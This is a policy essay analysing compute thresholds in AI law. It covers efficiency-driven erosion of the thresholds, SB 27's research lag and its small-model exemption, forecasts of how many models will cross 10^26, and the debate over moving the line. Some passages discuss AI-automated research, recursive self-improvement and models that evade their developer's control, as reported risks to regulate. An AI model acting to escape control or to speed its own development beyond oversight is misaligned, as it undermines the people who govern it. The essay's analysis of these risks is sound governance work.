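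The opposite correction would raise the line in step with the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still puts their compute growth at 5× a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, compute grows about 150-fold over 3.1 years, so the line would have to rise from 10^26 to about 1.5 × 10^28. The ends of the interval give 7 × 10^27 and 2.6 × 10^28.

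A threshold of 1.5 × 10^28 operations would probably cover no existing model. Extending the trend from Grok 4 puts the largest training run of December 2026 at about 5 × 10^27 operations, a third of the raised threshold. This keeps the original proportion, because extending the same trend back to October 2023 puts the largest run of that time at about a third of 10^26. A legislator who wanted the threshold to match today's largest run would choose 5 × 10^27.

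Estimates of this growth have changed considerably. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) estimated that compute for the largest models was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3× a year. At that rate, the threshold would have had to rise only to about 4 × 10^27.

With r = 3 and fivefold growth, the two corrected lines are already about 4,400× apart, and the gap widens 15-fold each year, so no single number can satisfy both aims for long. A model trained today with just under 10^26 operations has an effective compute of about 3 × 10^27 in 2023 terms, so the law now exempts much more capable models than it did then. But the fixed line, which was three times the largest training run in 2023, is about a fiftieth of the largest run today, so it also covers many more of the leading companies' models.

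The upward correction may not keep growing so fast. Part of the growth came from training runs, which have lengthened about 1.4× a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029). If runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6×, unless developers compensate with more chips.

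Chip supply could also become a constraint. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the world's total computing capacity, which they can't do indefinitely. Once they hold a large share of that capacity, their growth will depend more on chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, half the rate at which training runs have grown.

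### Why the rate might slow

The formula assumes that r stays constant, which can't be true forever. At r = 10, it would reduce a requirement of 10^26 operations to a single operation in 26 years.

There must be some limit to what a model can learn from a small training run. A model can't recall a fact that was missing from its training text, and it needs enough parameters to store the facts it has seen. Nobody has found where this limit is. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 did well on competition mathematics but poorly on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on stored knowledge. This suggests that the compute needed for well-defined kinds of reasoning may keep falling long after the compute needed for broad expertise has stopped falling. Search tools complicate this, since a model that can look things up needs to store fewer facts.

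If efficiency gains depend on scale, progress would be even slower for developers with small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only about 20×, less than the 32× they attribute to better chips over ten years under Moore's law. Scale dependence hardly affects a crossing from 10^27 to 10^26, because both are enormous runs, but it matters more for the backward correction. The 3× rate comes from a period when training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so part of it may be a result of that growth. If so, the compute needed to match a 2023 run of 10^26 has fallen by less than 30×, and the corrected line should be somewhat above 3.3 × 10^24.

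Progress may also be much less smooth than an annual rate suggests. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and they suspect that future progress will also depend on rare new designs. If so, r would be low in most years and very high in a few. A smooth formula could then be right on average over a decade and still be wrong by years about when a given capability will fall below the threshold.

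Research also needs compute. A method that helps only at large scale can look unpromising in a small experiment, so Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute, whatever their cause, to slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute went into discovering 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded how fast the researchers' hardware was.

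Most of the innovations took little compute to develop. Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or a cap at eight H100 chips would alone have ruled out only about half of them. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, usually because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic and could be checked without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. For example, the work on ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

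The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, and a budget of 10^26 is 2.5 million times larger. They ran on a machine with eight chips much slower than the H100. The Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues consider by far the most valuable innovation, would therefore have been possible under either cap.

These figures leave out a lot of compute. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and companies often adopt a new method only after a much larger test than the one that introduced it. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, however much it helped, and covers neither post-training nor the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. But researchers with a limited budget would have been more careful with it, and might have looked for methods that suit small runs.

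Among algorithmic innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute to develop, the total used rose 2.53× a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.86 to 3.38. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress. But 10^24 is only a hundredth of the American threshold, and no current law limits research compute. A worldwide chip shortage might bring r down, but a duty to publish safety documents above 10^26 operations almost certainly won't.

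Secrecy could slow catch-up even if discovery continues at the same pace. CNAS expected developers without access to the best chips to trail the frontier by two to three years if algorithmic improvements stayed widely available. It also noted that some leading companies had begun to withhold information. So far, followers have trailed by less than CNAS expected. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies subject to American export controls, and the best open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by months.

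### Whether AI research will raise the rate

The best reason to expect a higher r is that AI systems now do part of the research. Staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

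METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The public can't check the reasoning in detail. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

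Doubling the pace of capability progress would much more than double r, because capability scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, so effective compute grows 15×. At twice the pace, two years of progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 15 × 15 = 225×. If training compute still grew only 5×, efficiency would have to grow 45×. If the pace instead rose by METR's lower figure of 1.4×, efficiency would have to grow about 9×. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP in about seven months in the first case and a little over a year in the second, instead of 2.1 years.

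This conversion is rough, and I would not rely on the 45× figure. Anthropic's training compute may not have grown at the industry's rate, and the index also rises when a company tunes its models to benchmarks or lets them reason for longer. More importantly, the speed-up is at one company that keeps its methods private. A developer working below 10^26 FLOP benefits only after those methods are leaked, published or discovered independently.

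Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up once the extra research compute is counted. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling both labor and research compute doubles progress, but doing so through labor alone takes about 3.5 times as much labor. If this is right, r can keep rising only as long as the supply of chips for experiments does.

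Barnett takes a different view in *The Closing Window*, warning that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, and that a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. The earlier catalogue of innovations suggests this is partly right. About a quarter of them needed almost no training compute, and an AI system with modest hardware might find more like them. The rest needed at least small training runs, and those get larger every year.

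Acceleration could also compound, as better models speed up the work on their successors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is similarly alarmed but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Even mild compounding shortens the crossing time. If r is 3 in the first year and 9 in the second, a tenfold fall takes about a year and a half instead of 2.1 years.

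The evidence from Google is mixed. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors) a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if AI speeds up coding and debugging while a slower step still limits the overall pace. The safety report is better evidence than an interview about product launches because it assessed the question directly.

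There is decent evidence of acceleration at one leading company, Anthropic, and not much elsewhere. That is enough to favor the upper half of the 3× to 20× range when forecasting 2027, but not to assume that every developer will soon improve at the same pace.

### Known capabilities and new ones

These crossing times all concern capabilities that a larger model has already shown. CNAS expected capabilities to spread in this order, from a few large developers to many others. A regulator can study the larger model, learn which tests reveal the danger, and prepare before the capability falls below the threshold. For a capability that first appears now at 5 × 10^27 operations, that interval is 3.6 years at r = 3 and 1.3 years at r = 20, though, as noted earlier, single skills can cross much sooner.

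The interval gets longer if the largest runs keep growing, because new capabilities then tend to appear further above the threshold. If those runs grow fivefold each year, each year of growth adds about 1.5 years to the interval at r = 3 and about eight months at r = 10. The interval shrinks if compute growth stalls while algorithmic progress speeds up.

The formula can't predict whether a new capability will appear below the line first, because in that case no larger model exists to supply C0. The outcome then depends on how the best developer below the line compares with the leaders. If the leaders train with 5 × 10^27 operations, a developer limited to 10^26 has to be more than 50 times as efficient to get ahead of them. Developers differ by up to 61× in the compute they need for a given capability, so this is just possible, but only if one of the most efficient developers has stayed small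 and the leaders are among the least efficient. The leaders can also apply any published method with 50 times the compute, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the leaders would gain more from it than the smaller developer.

New capabilities were once more likely to appear below the 10^26 threshold, because almost every model was below it. When OpenAI's o3 outscored virologists in April 2025, it had probably been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and few if any models had used many more.

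The most likely exceptions now are narrow. A small developer might collect unusual data in a field that the leaders ignore, or train for an ability that they deliberately avoid. A broader exception would be a new kind of AI that needs far less compute than current methods. Barnett calls this possibility speculative but thinks it could make training thresholds obsolete. The first developer of such an AI might start below 10^26 FLOP, in which case regulators would have no larger model to learn from and no time to prepare.

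## Does efficiency defeat compute-based definitions?

Many critics of compute thresholds think that better algorithms will eventually make them useless. Their reasoning, the erosion argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law targets models that could cause catastrophic harm.
2. The compute needed for any fixed ability keeps falling.
3. The legal line stays where it is, or rises.
4. So models with the targeted ability will fall outside the law.

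In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that fixed cutoffs work well for quantities that hardly change, such as the birth weight below which a baby gets extra care. But the relationship between compute and performance changes quickly, so Hooker expects a fixed line to miss models that deserve an audit. Barnett applies similar reasoning to a more drastic policy, an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, and considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

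Some supporters of thresholds accept much of this. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) warn that a law without a way to update its definitions may soon stop covering the systems its drafters had in mind. They still recommend combining compute thresholds with other measures.

### Fixed dangers and a moving frontier

The first premise fits the American state laws well. Their definition of catastrophic risk, set out for SB 53 in a California State Assembly committee analysis, is based on deaths, injuries and damage. Besides expert-level help with weapons, it covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades the control of its developer or user. These criteria don't depend on what other models can do. A model that could help someone kill 50 people in 2026 could probably still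 do so in 2030, even if it looked unimpressive by then.

The systemic-risk category in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, is mainly for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Heim and Koessler think this refers to a group that changes over time, because lawmakers would have named a date if they had wanted to fix the standard to one. On that interpretation, models below the compute threshold can reach 2024's frontier capabilities without defeating the law's purpose.

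*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities not yet seen in existing ones. Regulators know least about the newest models, so a report about one of them is worth more than another report about a familiar system. If the aim is to find unknown dangers, a fixed compute threshold may cover too many models rather than too few. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 will have passed 10^25.

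But an old danger can remain serious after a newer one appears. Heim and Koessler accept this and write that a threshold below the frontier could be justified if society adapts too slowly to rising capabilities. A law that follows only the frontier therefore rests on the assumption that someone else will deal with each generation of capabilities before it spreads. California's definition concerns the harm itself, so it doesn't allow for that assumption.

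### Falling requirements and lines that can move

Hooker supports the second premise with cases where small models beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years.

These comparisons exaggerate the fall in training compute, because developers often train small models on much more text. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama-3 8B, while Falcon 180B's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6 × N × D formula, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations to train and Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24, roughly five times as many. Some of the leaderboard gains probably came from tuning models to the tests. The annual rates measured in controlled comparisons are better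 evidence, and even the low ones support the premise.

Heim and Koessler reply that the link between compute and risk will probably weaken gradually. They also doubt that improvements made after pre-training will let a model skip several generations of scaling, partly because some of these work better in larger models. A gradual change would give legislators time to respond, provided they could tell how much the link had weakened.

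Hooker doubts that anyone can reliably predict a model's abilities from its training compute. Scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than they predict particular abilities, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been erratic. The 2023 executive order, for example, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM used six times that amount, yet Hooker saw no clear sign that it was more dangerous than earlier models.

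This objection is separate from erosion. Lowering the threshold on a schedule could correct for erosion if algorithms improved at a known, steady rate. But if nobody knows how much compute a dangerous ability takes, the threshold may have been wrong from the start, and adjusting it for efficiency would preserve the error.

The third premise, a forecast about legislators, is the easiest to prove wrong. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold to reflect technical developments. California's AB 1, introduced in December 2026, would lower the state's threshold to 10^25 operations and add outside evaluators who work inside the companies, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

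If efficiency improves 3× a year, a threshold of 10^25 operations would now permit about as much capability as 3 × 10^26 operations would have produced with the methods of October 2023. AB 1 would offset most but not all of the efficiency gains since then, and further gains would immediately start to weaken the new threshold.

### Who finds a new danger first

A more ambitious reply is that regulators still get warning even though efficiency gains weaken the threshold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level for the same money, including those who already spend the most. The paper's model includes falling chip prices, but only algorithmic gains affect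 a threshold measured in operations.

Suppose a small developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a leading company trains one with 5 × 10^27, and algorithms then become three times as efficient. With the same number of operations, the small developer's next run matches what 2.7 × 10^26 operations would have achieved with the old methods, so it can produce a model that used to require crossing the American threshold of 10^26. The leader's next run matches 1.5 × 10^28 operations with the old methods. The leader still has about 56 times as much effective compute as the small developer, and its previous run had already passed the small developer's new level.

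A new danger that requires a lot of general ability should therefore appear first at a company the law covers. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the same prediction because the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. The leaders' advantage may be even larger in real markets than in the simple model. Pilz and colleagues point out that the biggest spenders have increased their budgets faster than everyone else and increasingly keep their best methods secret.

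The prediction works less well for specialized models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3 in the same period. They think similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A general threshold of 10^26, or even 10^25, would miss a model like that.

Performance ceilings also reduce the leaders' advantage. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a huge training budget now barely improves performance on that task. Some dangerous tasks may have a similar ceiling. If a model can already guide a novice through every written step of an attack, a more capable model may add little, and smaller developers can catch up completely.

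A large model serves as a warning only if someone notices what it can do and tells the people who need to know. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may miss a capability until users find it. If the developer has published the model's weights by then, there is no period when only a few companies have the capability.

These exceptions matter, but the reply is persuasive for broad capabilities. A compute threshold can therefore remain useful for detecting new dangers long after some models with already known dangers fall below it.

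### Cheaper copies of a known danger

The same model predicts that the danger will spread from the largest developer to mid-sized companies and eventually to individuals. The largest developer will have more powerful systems by then, but that doesn't make the individuals' systems safe.

The outcome depends on how society uses the interval, which Pilz and colleagues call the critical period. In cybersecurity, a company with a better model can find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. In biology, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict laboratory equipment, so that knowing how to make a pathogen isn't enough to produce one.

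Some of these defenses may fail however early the warning comes. A very capable protein model may be unable to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. Hospitals and water companies can also take much longer to install a fix than defenders took to find it. Kimi K3.1 Pro took four months to catch up with Claude Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges, which suggests that defenders can have little time.

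Heim and Koessler would answer that a compute threshold was meant only as a first filter. They criticize Hooker for paying too little attention to that limited role, and argue that most AI rules, such as criminal law and liability for accidents, should apply to everyone regardless of compute. A filter can miss some dangerous models and still be worth having if it finds many others with little effort.

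This is a sound defense of having a threshold, but it doesn't solve the problem of copies. The filter misses the models that took the least compute to train, which are also the ones the most people can afford to make, and every year models in that group gain more dangerous abilities. Criminal law can punish someone who uses such a model in an attack, but usually only after the attack or a serious attempt. The remaining protection has to come from rules that apply below the threshold, or from defenses that don't depend on knowing who trained the model.

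### The exemption in California's SB 27

Another California bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a harder case for defenders of compute thresholds because its purpose is to slow AI development. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the bill on December 7, 2026. Its main provisions would take effect on April 1, 2027.

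The first is a cap on the share of a company's compute that may go to frontier AI research and development. The second is a deployment lag. A company could not use a frontier model to automate frontier AI research for a set period after last changing the model's weights. It could still train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the lag.

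Both provisions apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill uses the same compute threshold to define a frontier model, so models below it are exempt from the lag.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but think this exemption could make it much less effective. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors. The lag is supposed to make companies do their research with older models. But a company could train a new model with just under 10^25 operations and use it immediately. Lifland and colleagues think such a model can probably already beat the older, larger models that companies could still use under a lag of several months. If research with small models were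 also exempt from the compute cap, the bill would be even less effective.

The replies that work for a reporting law don't help here. It doesn't matter that large companies discover new capabilities first, because they would be the ones using the exempt models. The small model only has to be more useful for research than any other model the company may legally use, even if it falls short of the best model in the world.

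The rates from earlier studies give a rough test of the claim. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a new model trained with 10^25 operations should match one trained t years earlier with 10^25 × r^t operations.

| Length of lag | Older model matched at r = 3 | At r = 10 | At r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
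| 6 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |

These figures are far below the compute probably used to train the leading companies' models. Extrapolating the trend from Grok 4 gives more than 2 × 10^27 operations for the largest training run of mid-2026, roughly fifty times the training compute that the small model could match after a six-month lag at r = 20. On this evidence, Lifland and colleagues' claim looks too strong for general ability.

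It may still be true of some research tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, pre-trained with slightly under 10^25 operations, kept up with a Claude model five months older on AISI's short cyber tasks, but did worse than an even older one on the long simulated attack. AI research also includes both short and long tasks, so a small model might write and debug experiments very well but be worse at running a project for several weeks.

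A leading company could probably also make a better small model than DeepSeek did. It has its own unpublished methods, and it might train the small model on the outputs of its newest large one. The lag would prohibit using those outputs to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes, but it is unclear whether this bars training an exempt model on them.

Small models are also cheap to run, so the company could use many copies or let each one reason for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra computation could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. But the gains can level off. According to the paper, a model at GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount of computation.

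The case for changing the exemption holds even if small models aren't good enough today. Lifland and colleagues value the lag mainly as a way to slow progress after AI has automated AI research, when r could be far above 20. At r = 1,000, a new model trained with 10^25 operations would match a six-month-old model trained with 3 × 10^26, or a year-old one trained with 10^28. The exemption would therefore be most useful to companies when the lag was most needed. It would also give them more reason than they have now to put their best methods into small models.

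Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would not affect small developers, since the $1 billion spending test already excludes them. It might be a nuisance for large companies that use thousands of minor models for routine work, so a much lower limit could make sense instead. The spending test has a similar weakness. It counts only research on models above 10^25 operations, so a company might avoid the law altogether by moving enough of its research to smaller models.

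### Warning, spread and delay

The erosion argument does fairly little to weaken the threshold's use for early warning. A law that requires the largest developers to report on their newest models needs a line those models will cross, and 10^26 still provides one. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a skeptical post from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes thresholds as adequate for getting the leading companies to talk to the government, but probably ineffective for anything more robust. Barnett says the analysis in *The Closing Window* may not apply directly to systems based on reporting or legal liability. The threshold would fail as a warning system if a new kind of AI made large training runs unnecessary, or if the biggest developers stopped doing such runs.

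The argument is much stronger against a law meant to limit the spread of a known danger, because such a law has to cover later models that need less compute as well as the first. Arnold and Bernardo note that regulators can often let one report stand for several similar models when a rule mainly produces paperwork, but that a rule meant to prevent a particular use may also have to cover modified and distilled versions to stay effective.

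Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. At full speed, a hundred A100 chips can perform about 10^24 operations in a year, so an organization with one room of old hardware could train a model with an ability that takes 10^24. A legislature could set the threshold there, but it would struggle to find everyone who crossed it. In Barnett's extreme case, someone can train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip, and governing AI through compute would then probably be infeasible.

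Lowering the threshold also doesn't remove models that already exist. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival government that every copy of a model has been deleted. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model would be much easier than containing one afterwards.

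The erosion argument is strongest against laws that try to slow or stop development. Suppose governments banned all training above 10^26 operations when the best existing models had used 5 × 10^27. Developers who obeyed the ban could match those models within about four years, even at r = 3, unless the ban also slowed their research. After that, new capabilities would appear first in models below the line. The reassuring prediction of Pilz and colleagues depends on someone continuing to train much larger models, which the ban would prevent.

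Pilz and colleagues saw a version of this problem in proposals for leading developers to pause together. A pause is easiest to arrange while only a few companies can make a dangerous model, but the access effect would keep increasing the number of companies that can during the pause. Barnett concludes that the compute limit would have to fall as efficiency improved, and that governments would probably also need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Enforcing those restrictions could involve tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, and would become far harder once AI systems could do the research themselves.

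## Should the threshold rise toward 10^27?

As compute requirements fall, a fixed threshold becomes too high to cover models that reproduce a known dangerous capability with less compute. As training runs grow, the same threshold can also seem too low, because a rule meant for a handful of models ends up covering dozens. Raising the US threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would reduce that number again.

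In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary by Michelle Lopes Maldonado for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argues that as more models follow, the law imposes a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. Maldonado says it also blurs the difference between a few exceptional models and the much larger number of capable ones. Regulators have reason to worry too, since an office that receives eighty reports a year will probably read each one less carefully than one that receives eight.

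### Forecasts of how many models will cross 10^26

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 45 to 148. They started with Epoch AI's records of notable models from 2017 to 2023, which show how developers divided training compute among runs of different sizes. They then projected total compute forward at about 4.1× a year, split it among simulated models in a similar way, and counted how many exceeded each threshold. More models cross the 10^26 threshold each year than the year before because growing budgets allow second-rank developers, as well as the leaders, to train models above it.

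Kumar and Manning also counted the models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. That definition covers 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The figure of 81 is a running total, so it should be compared with four years at about 15 a year, or 60. Over the whole period, the fixed line covers only about a third more models than one that follows the frontier, though the difference would be larger in the later years.

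Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those points would give about 106 models at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but well inside their interval. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's data and extrapolate from past growth in compute, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent forecasts would.

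That growth may be slower than Kumar and Manning assumed. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. Five years of growth at 3.3× a year instead of 4.1× yields about a third as much compute. Developers could make up some of the difference by using a larger share of their chips for training, but they also need those chips for experiments and serving customers.

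### The largest runs are smaller than expected

Our World in Data released a chart of Epoch AI's database on December 2, 2026. Among models with compute estimates, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has the highest, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, so none has reached 10^27.

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, came out fourteen months before GPT-6 Astra. The compute estimates for the two models imply growth of only about 1.7× a year, well below the earlier fivefold trend. At fivefold growth, the largest run would have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September. Extrapolations from Grok 4 that put the largest run of December 2026 at 5 × 10^27 therefore look several times too high.

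About half of the 1,102 notable models in the chart's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so the chart may be missing a larger run. But Anthropic has now revealed that some of the missing figures are low. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, cites a December 4 statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that some took considerably less. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

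"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations, that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. He had previously put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26. These are informed guesses from outside the company, and the size of his revision suggests that other people's estimates may also be unreliable.

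Such errors may arise when researchers estimate compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI did this for some language models when it compiled a list of models above 10^25 operations, because their developers had published too little information. If a developer has unusually efficient methods, its model can get high scores from a small training run, and this kind of estimate will overstate the compute used. Counts of models above a threshold will then be too high, and the error will grow as the efficiency gap between the best developers and the rest widens.

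Epoch AI's projection of 30 models above the threshold comes due within weeks. Outsiders can't properly check it, because some models above the threshold go uncounted when their compute figures are missing, and benchmark-based estimates may wrongly place others above it. Growth has been slow since Grok 4, which makes the lower half of Kumar and Manning's interval for 2028 more likely than the upper half.

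GPT-6 Astra's training compute also weakens, for now, the complaint that the American threshold covers too many models. A tenth of that compute is 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the fixed threshold of 10^26 is now almost exactly a tenth of the largest known run. It therefore covers about the same models as a definition that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, which Kumar and Manning expect to keep capturing 14 to 16 models a year.

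### The dispute over 10^25

Public debate in late 2026 was mostly about lowering the threshold. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. According to IT之家, since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the draft treated every model above 10^25 operations as a frontier model. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal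 legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) summarizes his argument that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed line, and that rich companies can more easily afford to comply than small rivals.

The estimate for GPT-6 Astra supports Sacks's figure for the very largest models, but that figure doesn't describe the frontier in general, because McCandlish says that some of the Claude models that advanced it used less than 10^26 operations. Several of the most capable models in the world would then fall between 10^25 and 10^26, along with Kimi K3. A model below 10^26 could therefore come from a small developer or from one as large as Anthropic.

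McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. That is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic chose 10^25 to burden competitors. It doesn't fully answer Sacks, though, since a company of Anthropic's size can pay for many more compliance staff than a start-up can, even if it has more models to report.

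Sacks has not proposed 10^27 as a legal line. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through an approval regime. Liability makes a company pay for harm its product causes regardless of training compute, so a supporter of liability has little need for a compute threshold. Maldonado doesn't ask for 10^27 either, and instead wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

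Some advisers in Europe favor raising the EU's line from 10^25 to 10^26, which would match the American states. The enacted state laws, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, all use 10^26. None of these laws and bills sets a reporting line at 10^27. A 10^27 line is less a sponsored proposal than the direction implied by complaints that the threshold covers too much.

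### Treaty ceilings at 10^27 and 10^24

Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre have each proposed 10^27 FLOP for a different purpose, as an international ceiling above which nobody could lawfully train a model. Scher, who made the catch-up estimates, has joined colleagues in proposing a much lower ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

A company may train a model above a reporting line if it reports the run, but it may not train one above a ceiling. To enforce a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a government would have to know about large runs well before they reached it, so it would want reports on runs below 10^27, perhaps far below. Support for such a ceiling is therefore not a reason to raise the reporting line to 10^27, and if anything is a reason to keep the line where it is.

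| Position | Number | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Prohibit larger training runs |
| Anthropic, since June 2026 | 10^25 | Bring large developers' models under regulation |
| California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Require reports, with further duties for large developers |
| Center for Data Innovation | No fixed number | Define frontier models by capability |
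| Sacks | No line proposed; objects to 10^25 | Rely on product liability |
| Miotti; Aguirre | 10^27 | Prohibit larger training runs |

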